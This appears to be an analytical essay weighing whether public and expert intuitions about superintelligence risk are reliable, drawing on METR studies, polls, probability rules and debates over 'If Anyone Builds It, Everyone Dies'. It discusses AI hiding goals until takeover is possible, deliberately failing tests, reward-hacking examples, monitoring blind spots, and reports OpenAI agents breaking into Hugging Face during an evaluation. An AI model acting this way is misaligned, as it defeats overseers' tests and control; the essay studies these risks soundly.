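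AI may be making the steps larger. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speedup is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI also expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly even if it began slowly, and people would most need time during those stages.

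The public can't see every step, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is understandable, but outsiders have to judge the pace of progress without the redacted evidence.

The least certain assumption is that later systems will resemble earlier ones. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and Altman expects AI's emergent behaviours to become harder to predict. This is a good reason to proceed step by step and check what happens each time. But if each new system is harder to predict from the one before, gradual release will do less and less to train people's intuition.

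### What the public expects

By autumn 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT every week, but Americans still seemed uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll from October, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These polls don't show whether using AI changed what people expect from it. To find out, pollsters would have to question the same people before and after they started using it, or compare users with similar people who never used it. The answer "too fast" also isn't a prediction, since someone can correctly foresee what AI will do and still dislike it.

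METR's survey of technical workers is more informative about expectations, though it covers a very unusual group. The median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The figure would reach 2.7 if it rose by the same amount as in the previous year, or 3.1 if it rose by the same factor. So even people who regularly used AI expected the growth to slow.

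They may be right, since growth could slow, and their estimates of past gains may be too high. But members of the public on LEAP's panel similarly expected the length of software tasks AI can complete to grow far more slowly than the trend implied. People may find it easier to notice what AI can do now than how quickly that is changing.

### What ten safe steps prove

Suppose that companies have released ten systems, each more powerful than the last, and that none has caused a disaster. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will. The rule assumes that every release has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster, and that at the start every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of ten safe releases in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so seeing them makes high values of *p* much less likely. The average of *p*, weighted by (1 − *p*)¹⁰, is 1/12. The same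 reasoning gives a 48% chance that at least one of the next ten releases will cause a disaster.

The rule also works only if the steps are alike. In an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a case where they aren't. A doctor advises her patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, because nobody knows if it is safe. He takes it and is fine. She warns him not to go higher, but he takes 250 mg and then 500 mg without harm. By now he considers her a fraud, and he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

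After three safe doses, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next dose will kill the patient, whether that dose is 501 mg or 50,000 mg. It would be better to estimate where the lethal dose lies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor is sure it is between 100 and 10,000 mg, and that each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. At first, there is a 15% chance that it is between 500 and 1,000 mg. Once the patient has survived 500 mg, this rises to 23%, because lethal doses of 500 mg or less have been ruled out.

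The patient is partly right, though. If the doctor had first thought the drug was 50% likely to be harmless at all these doses, the patient's survival at 500 mg should raise her estimate to 61%. She should therefore worry less about the drug in general, even though the next doubling would still have a 9% chance of killing him, slightly more than the 7.5% she would have given that range at the start.

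Alexander concludes that if someone warns that something "will happen eventually" and might happen now, the prediction hasn't failed if it doesn't happen now. This seems right if the warning gave a low probability to it happening now. A doctor who thinks each dose has a 5% chance of being fatal should expect three safe doses in a row 86% of the time. But if she had put the chance at 90%, three safe doses would show that she was badly calibrated.

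Altman writes that OpenAI was nervous about GPT-2 because the company wasn't sure how the model would affect society, and that this nervousness was obviously misplaced in retrospect. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't show OpenAI should have been sure of this beforehand.

### Does the decisive step differ in kind?

A larger dose of a drug is still the same drug, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the decisive step in AI will be different in kind. After that step, an AI could kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals if it tried, which it couldn't do before. Researchers have to make AI safe before the step, using methods that keep working after it.

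Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in a supplement to the book, which a reader quotes in the comments on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. Suppose you are considering making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, and you first test him as mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army.

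This argument holds even if AI improves smoothly. At some point a system will for the first time be right to think it could take over, and nobody will have watched a system in that position before. Researchers could try to trick a weaker system into thinking it had the chance, but they would need a theory of how its mind works and how that will change as it becomes more capable. They couldn't fully test that theory in advance.

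One commenter replies that a new situation may not differ in any way that matters. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI planning Bostrom's "treacherous turn", unlike an ordinary machine, would have a reason to behave well until its situation changed. Their argument therefore depends on whether AI systems will have goals that give them such a reason, and whether they will hide those goals successfully.

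*A non-review*, whose author works on AI safety, argues that AIs that secretly wanted power would be very unlikely to hide it for long. There would be many generations of AIs like Bob. They would start with an intern's work, then manage teams, and perhaps later run a town and a province, with real consequences at every stage. All of them would have to hide their desire for power perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The author therefore expects increasingly serious failures well before any catastrophe. If people still failed to prevent one, it would be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

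Developers have already learned from visible failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and by September Lehane was reporting that the company had isolated its models more strongly and was monitoring them more widely.

Having many chances to catch an AI hiding bad intentions helps less when those chances are closely related. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten generations has bad intentions and an 80% chance of hiding them. If these chances are independent, all ten will succeed only 11% of the time. If they all benefit from the same blind spot in the tests, the figure could be close to 80%. Another commenter adds that researchers can fix only the failures they see. They may improve their monitoring after each one, but they won't know whether it catches everything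 until a system could actually take over.

Each generation of AI might also help people test the next. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI about as capable as humans could build a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust, which could then do the same. OpenAI has similar plans. In *Built for broad benefit*, it expects that AI may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, and that researchers will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

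Such a chain could contain many steps. If each step has a 99% chance of producing a successor as trustworthy as the system before it, all 50 steps in a 50-step chain will succeed about 61% of the time. Making the steps ten times smaller would require 500 steps, so it would help only if each step carried less than a tenth of the original risk.

Even if the chain worked, it wouldn't keep human intuition up to date. People would trust the newest system because of checks by earlier systems, much as they accept a long computer proof that nobody can follow by intuition.

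### Getting used to AI

People can get used to AI without getting better at judging it. The developers in METR's first trial hardly changed their estimate of how much time AI saved them, even after many hours of use. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent was willing to give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence of how useful the tools are, but it does suggest that people become attached to them, which could happen even if they judge them inaccurately.

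People may also mainly remember the most striking things AI has done for them. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken much longer by hand but doesn't matter much to her project. Suppose it takes 20 minutes instead of eight hours. She may remember that AI made her 24 times as fast, but if she would never have built the dashboard without it, AI hasn't saved her any time.

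Seven people in the survey claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. People who rarely use AI probably rely even more on striking examples, since they hear mostly about its greatest successes and silliest mistakes. Those examples are a poor guide to how well AI will do an ordinary task.

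People can also get used to repeated accidents. *A non-review* accepts that people might "explain away" a series of growing failures. One commenter warns that researchers who try to drive the failure rate in their tests to zero will see every reduction as progress. A lower rate may mean that a system is safer, or that its remaining failures are harder to detect.

People could learn more from each release if they recorded their expectations beforehand, as METR's developers did, but most users never do.

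## Does unreliable intuition favour alarm, reassurance or suspended judgment?

If people's intuitions about superintelligence are unreliable, that favours neither alarm nor reassurance. Someone who dismisses an AI takeover because it sounds like science fiction has never had feedback on judgments of that kind, and neither has someone who finds it obvious that a much smarter mind would push humans aside.

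It also weakens the arguments on both sides, because people mostly judge by intuition how plausible each premise is. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog was unusually explicit about this in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks humanity has five chances to avoid losing control to an AI with the wrong goals:

- Nobody ever builds a superintelligence (10%).
- If someone does, ordinary training gives it acceptable goals (70%).
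- If ordinary training fails, better methods work (70%).
- If those fail too, people notice the danger and shut the AI down (60%).
- If they don't, the AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that humanity misses all five is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He considers himself an optimist, though he finds even this figure appalling. But no experience could have taught him whether 70% was a better estimate than 50%. If he lowered his three middle estimates, 70%, 70% and 60%, by 20 points each, the chance of missing all five would be 11%.

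Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who break an event into stages tend to give each stage a middling probability and to forget that the event could come about in other ways. They also adjust their later estimates too little when they assume that earlier safeguards have failed. If ordinary training and better methods have both failed, AI is probably harder to understand than people thought, so people may be less likely to notice the danger in time. Bentham's Bulldog knows about the fallacy and thinks he avoided it, because he estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed.

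Harms points out that the same method can also make disaster look likely. Suppose that humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and that someone puts the chance of surviving each year at 99% because that sounds reasonable. The chance of a disaster within the century is then 63%. Multiplying makes whichever outcome we divide into steps look unlikely, whether that is survival or disaster.

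### Does uncertainty make disaster unlikely?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) draws a reassuring conclusion from human ignorance. He argues that when the printing press was new, nobody foresaw its effects. It made the scientific revolution possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term effects of such radical changes, so he recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely.

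Cowen also thinks that arguing at length about the future makes people pessimistic, because it is easier to destroy than to create, and much easier to describe how everything could end than how a complicated society will hold together. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by recording people's estimates before and after long discussions. But it would only explain why some people are alarmed, not what estimate they should have started with.

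The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Suppose astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus. If we list a hundred possibilities and only one is that they kill everyone, we might put the danger at 1%. But we could halve that figure by thinking up another hundred harmless possibilities, without learning anything about the aliens.

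Cowen is right that any detailed scenario is unlikely, but "AI causes human extinction" covers many detailed scenarios. If there were 1,000 equally likely futures and 300 of them ended in extinction, each future would have a probability of only 0.1%, but extinction would have a probability of 30%.

Cowen also has an argument that doesn't depend on this mistake. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. People will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, but AI at least gives them something in return. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

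This is a better argument, since refusing a technology can be dangerous too. But to conclude that people should go ahead, Cowen has to judge that a world with advanced AI is a better bet than one without it. He does expect the good effects to outweigh the bad considerably, yet he also says nobody can forecast the long-term effects of a radical technology.

### What does total ignorance imply?

Alexander offers his own rule for ignorance. If you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. This sounds reasonable when the only possible answers are yes and no. But suppose you learn that "greeblic" is one of a hundred colours and that every bloxor has exactly one of them. You still know nothing that favours any colour, and the same rule now gives 1%. Treating "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't kill everyone" as equally likely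 is therefore as arbitrary as treating a hundred scenarios as equally likely. (Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI himself. He put the chance of extinction at 33% after thinking about it for a long time.)

Philosophers call this rule the principle of indifference. *Against Self-Location* (2024) illustrates the problem with a needle that could be tilted at any angle. Suppose the needle is 10 cm long, and we want to know the chance that its top is less than 5 cm higher than its bottom. If every angle between upright and flat is equally likely, the chance is one third, because the needle must be within 30 degrees of flat. If every height between 0 and 10 cm is equally likely, the chance is one half. If we know nothing else about the needle, we have no reason to prefer either answer.

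Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much this can matter for AI. He discusses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which humanity survives if at least one of four safeguards works: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, AI has goals that make it harmless, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. Someone who knows nothing about any of these might give each a 50% chance of working if the earlier ones fail, which puts the chance of disaster at 6.25%.

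Grossi then divides the last safeguard, detecting dangerous AI, by method. Some methods rely on other, trustworthy AI, and these fail if nobody has built any. If they make up half of the possible methods, the last safeguard has only a 25% chance of working, and the chance of disaster rises to 9.4%. Also separating out methods that depend on a research ban raises it to 10.4%. But there may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one unknown safeguard with a 50% chance of working halves the original figure to 3.1%, and adding four lowers it to 0.39%.

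These figures differ by a factor of 27, although nobody has learned anything about AI between one and the next. Grossi infers from the first two changes that the danger is significantly higher than 6.25%, but his unknown safeguards are an equally good reason to think it might be lower. It seems safer to infer that ignorance doesn't support any particular figure.

Opinions about the safeguards matter even more. Someone who gives each of the four a 90% chance of working gets a 0.01% chance of disaster, and someone who gives each a 25% chance gets 32%. Cappelen and his colleagues consider very strong optimism unjustified, though Svarc, in a reply, asks whether their arguments show that it is unreasonable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating such a probability, so every published figure is a subjective estimate.

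### Counting the goals an AI could have

A well-known argument for alarm also starts from ignorance. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and humans would survive under only a tiny share of them. Unless we have good reason to think training will produce one of those few, the AI's goal will probably be fatal to us.

We can't call a share of possible goals tiny without a measure, a rule that assigns a probability to each group of goals. Counting won't work because there are infinitely many possible goals. An AI could want to make one paper clip, or two, or three, and so on. *Scheming AIs* (2023), which uses a similar argument about AI that deceives its trainers, concedes that the space of goals isn't well defined and needs a measure rather than a literal count.

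One natural measure favours goals with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the language used. Suppose each extra binary digit in a goal's description halves the goal's probability. If, to use invented numbers, it takes 100 digits to describe making paper clips and 1,000 to describe what humans want, making paper clips is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as likely. But an AI that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing may already have a concept of what humans want. If it can express that goal in 90 digits, and making paper clips still takes 100, the goal of doing what humans want is about 1,000 times as likely.

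*Counting arguments in AI safety* makes this objection, and a commenter answers that humane goals will be rare under almost any measure unless someone deliberately builds human values into the measure. The post's author replies that the vast majority of possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet legs are common among intelligent animals because natural selection favoured them. We have to know what an AI's training selects for to know whether it will have humane goals.

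The commenter largely agrees that the details of training matter most. In his rough illustration, the chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network is friendly is almost zero. It rises to around 20% if developers start from a model trained on human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. So even a defender of the argument bases nearly all of his final estimate on beliefs about training.

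In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the argument to a creationist one. Creationists calculate that a working protein almost never arises by chance, but they assume that all its parts must come together at once. Gyges says this is like concluding that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Similarly, AI developers start from human data and earlier systems rather than drawing minds at random, and they can study each system before building the next.

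Gyges believes that the counting argument is the real basis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harms, who shares the authors' pessimism, says that this pessimism comes from years of searching for solutions without finding one. If Harms is right, refuting the counting argument would remove only part of their case.

A process that isn't random can also miss its target every time, like an archer whose bow always pulls to the left. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a program that put a bucket over its head when researchers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

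Thorstad argues that such mistakes fall far short of catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but it wouldn't be dangerous. He also separates three claims that people often combine: that power would help with many goals, that many AI systems would therefore seek power, and that they would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To establish the last claim, one has to show that AI systems would care so little about people that they would accept humanity's permanent loss of control in pursuit of their goals.

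His evidence that they would care is weaker. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a fairly old model could identify the right answer, not that a far more powerful system would act on it when it had a task to finish. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, even though GPT-4o's successors can presumably explain why that is wrong.

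### Experience and long arguments

Perhaps people should form no firm opinion until they have more experience. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that we can learn what causes what only by observation. Nobody could have worked out by pure reasoning that gunpowder explodes. Whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity is also a question about cause and effect, and nobody has observed a superintelligence. Hume also warned against long chains of reasoning about practical affairs, because something unexpected usually happens.

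A follower of Hume would therefore trust experiments on existing AI more than abstract arguments about future AI, and would distrust confident reassurance as much as confident alarm. But people can sometimes predict things that nobody has observed. Physicists calculated that Fermi's theory must fail by 620 GeV long before they could test it at such energies, because they had a precise theory that worked at lower energies. Nobody has a comparable theory of the goals of AI systems. Waiting for experience would also be dangerous if the first superintelligence might kill everyone.

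The forecaster Nuño Sempere has more specific doubts about long arguments. Many of the concepts in the case for alarm date from the 2000s, when people imagined AI as something like an ideal reasoner rather than a network trained on human data. He isn't sure which of the old worries, such as a boundless desire for power, still apply. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be very dangerous, but he doesn't accept that the full danger must appear as soon as AI surpasses humans.

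Sempere uses a tax on land to illustrate the general problem. Nobody can make more land, so taxing its value seemingly can't discourage anyone from doing anything useful. Each step of this argument looks sound. But the government has to measure what the land would be worth without its buildings and other improvements, and errors in that measurement may cause harm. An imprecise concept such as "land value" or "goal" can hide a problem that people miss when they check the logic.

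He also suspects that the best-known arguments are a biased sample. People who find AI risk convincing may spend years developing arguments for it, while people who find it silly work on other things. A newcomer will then find the case for alarm much better developed, whether or not it is true. This point was stronger in 2023, when he wrote, than it is now, because Narayanan and Kapoor, Thorstad and others have since written detailed replies.

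Sempere still puts the chance of doom at about 10%. He considers estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes too confident, and suggests estimating the chance of disaster both if an argument is sound and if it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disaster is 80% likely if the argument is sound and 10% likely if it isn't. If the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, the overall probability of disaster is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%, or 59%.

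The same doubts affect a reassuring argument much more. If the argument implies a 0.1% chance of disaster and everything else stays the same, the overall probability is about 3%, thirty times as high. Someone who is unsure of their reasoning can't consistently keep a tiny probability unless they have an independent reason to think disaster unlikely. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell uses similar reasoning to defend a probability of about 1% that some global catastrophe will end humanity or its potential this century. He regards anything from 0.1% to 5% as reasonable, but admits that these numbers are basically made up.

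### When good behaviour proves nothing

Testing would normally give us more experience of AI, but the tests may teach us nothing if an AI might hide its aims until people can no longer stop it. Danaher compared this worry to a defence of belief in God, and also examined what each idea would mean in practice. If suffering may serve a hidden divine purpose, as the defence holds, someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree can't be sure that a rescue is right. Critics take this as a reason to reject the defence, since of course the person should help.

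Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument could lead to a similar paralysis. Bostrom suggests that an AI might fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it is. If so, a dangerous AI might already exist. Danaher, writing in 2015, mentions Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson as systems we would have to suspect. We could reject this as absurd, much as we ignore Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Or we could take it seriously and stop all AI research immediately. Danaher leaves that choice open and asks what standard of possibility people in this debate should apply.

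Bayes' rule suggests a more moderate response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous and that safe systems always pass a certain test. If dangerous systems pass it half the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to 11%. If dangerous systems always pass, the chance stays at 20%. A useless test is therefore no reason to worry more than before, except for people who had been counting on it for reassurance.

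A test's usefulness also depends on the system being tested. An AI can take Bostrom's "treacherous turn" only if it can recognise a test, plan ahead and hide its plans. Watson almost certainly couldn't do these things, so its good behaviour was informative. The more capable a system is, the less people can learn from its good behaviour, unless they have some other way to find out what it is trying to do.

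### What to do without an agreed probability

People who suspend judgment still have to act, since carrying on as before is also a choice. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and completely prevents a disaster that would cost 1,000. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%, so someone who estimates the chance at 1% and someone who estimates it at 50% can agree to buy it. Someone who thinks any figure from 0.01% to 30% is reasonable needs a further rule to decide, because the precaution prevents an average loss of only 0.1 units at the bottom of that range but 300 at the top.

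She could reduce the range to a single probability and compare expected values, but there are several ways to choose that probability. The average of the two ends is 15%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.55%.

| Probability she uses | Average loss without the precaution | Buy it for 1? | Buy it for 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (bottom of the range) | 0.1 | No | No |
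| 0.55% (geometric mean) | 5.5 | Yes | No |
| 15% (ordinary average) | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| 30% (top of the range) | 300 | Yes | Yes |

The cheap precaution is worth taking on either average. To reject it, she would have to be more than 99.7% sure that the bottom figure was right rather than the top one. Whether the expensive precaution is worth taking depends on how she averages, and she can't work out from her ignorance which method is correct.

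She can also postpone an expensive decision and pay for research. If she thinks the two ends of her range are equally likely to be right, she would pay 100 for the precaution, since the average loss without it is 150. If research could show in time which figure was right, she would need the precaution only half the time, so the research would be worth about 50. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much society should pay to remove the risk entirely, but does not predict how large the risk is.

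In January 2026, Chappell used this kind of reasoning in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. He argued that if there is even a 1% chance that people will build a superintelligence within a decade, and nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it, then AI risk deserves urgent research and precautions. If such a superintelligence had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the overall risk would be 0.1%, the level at which the precaution that costs 1 breaks even. His argument therefore supports cheap and effective measures much better than expensive ones. He leaves open what form the precautions should take.

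One commenter replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance of it arriving in this one is far below 1%. He noted that Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do in 1843, and that engineers didn't complete the first general-purpose electronic computer until 1945. Chappell answered that a decade of surprising progress isn't a typical decade, and that someone can be 99% sure that progress will soon stall and still allow a 1% chance of superintelligence. The mathematical results of the following months make it even harder to call this decade typical.

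The commenter also argued that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist yet. This is a serious objection even if the danger is real. A measure that costs 1 and prevents only a hundredth of the expected loss breaks even at a 10% chance of disaster instead of 0.1%. But researchers can study existing systems, and their findings are useful to the extent that later systems are similar.

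Another rule is precaution, which in its strict form means acting on the worst probability one can't rule out. In the example, she would use 30% and pay up to 300. This rule gives a clear answer, but the answer depends only on the most alarming estimate, so it matters a great deal which estimates count as reasonable.

Precaution also doesn't clearly favour either option when both could end in disaster. Grossi suggests that after accidents such as Chernobyl, people cut back nuclear research so much that they still rely on older, less safe reactors. Similarly, safety researchers might lose years of work to a ban on AI research that later fails, and people would then face a powerful AI they understood less well. Cowen fears that if America waits, China will lead instead. Someone who acts on the worst case has to compare these dangers with the danger of going ahead, and may be as unsure about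 one as the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever happens. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, could do great harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather take steps that help in many possible futures, such as protecting computer systems better and collecting reports of accidents. For similar reasons, Sempere favours measures such as bunkers, which could protect people from dangers nobody has foreseen.

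Suppose such a measure costs 0.05 and reduces the loss from a disaster from 1,000 to 400. Even at a 0.01% chance of disaster, it prevents an average loss of 0.06, so it is worth taking anywhere in the range. But if the chance is 30%, people who rely on it alone still face an average loss of 120, and the precaution that costs 1 would have been far better. Resilience also works only if some people survive to recover. A bunker might protect its occupants from an engineered pandemic, but probably not from a superintelligence that was trying to kill them.
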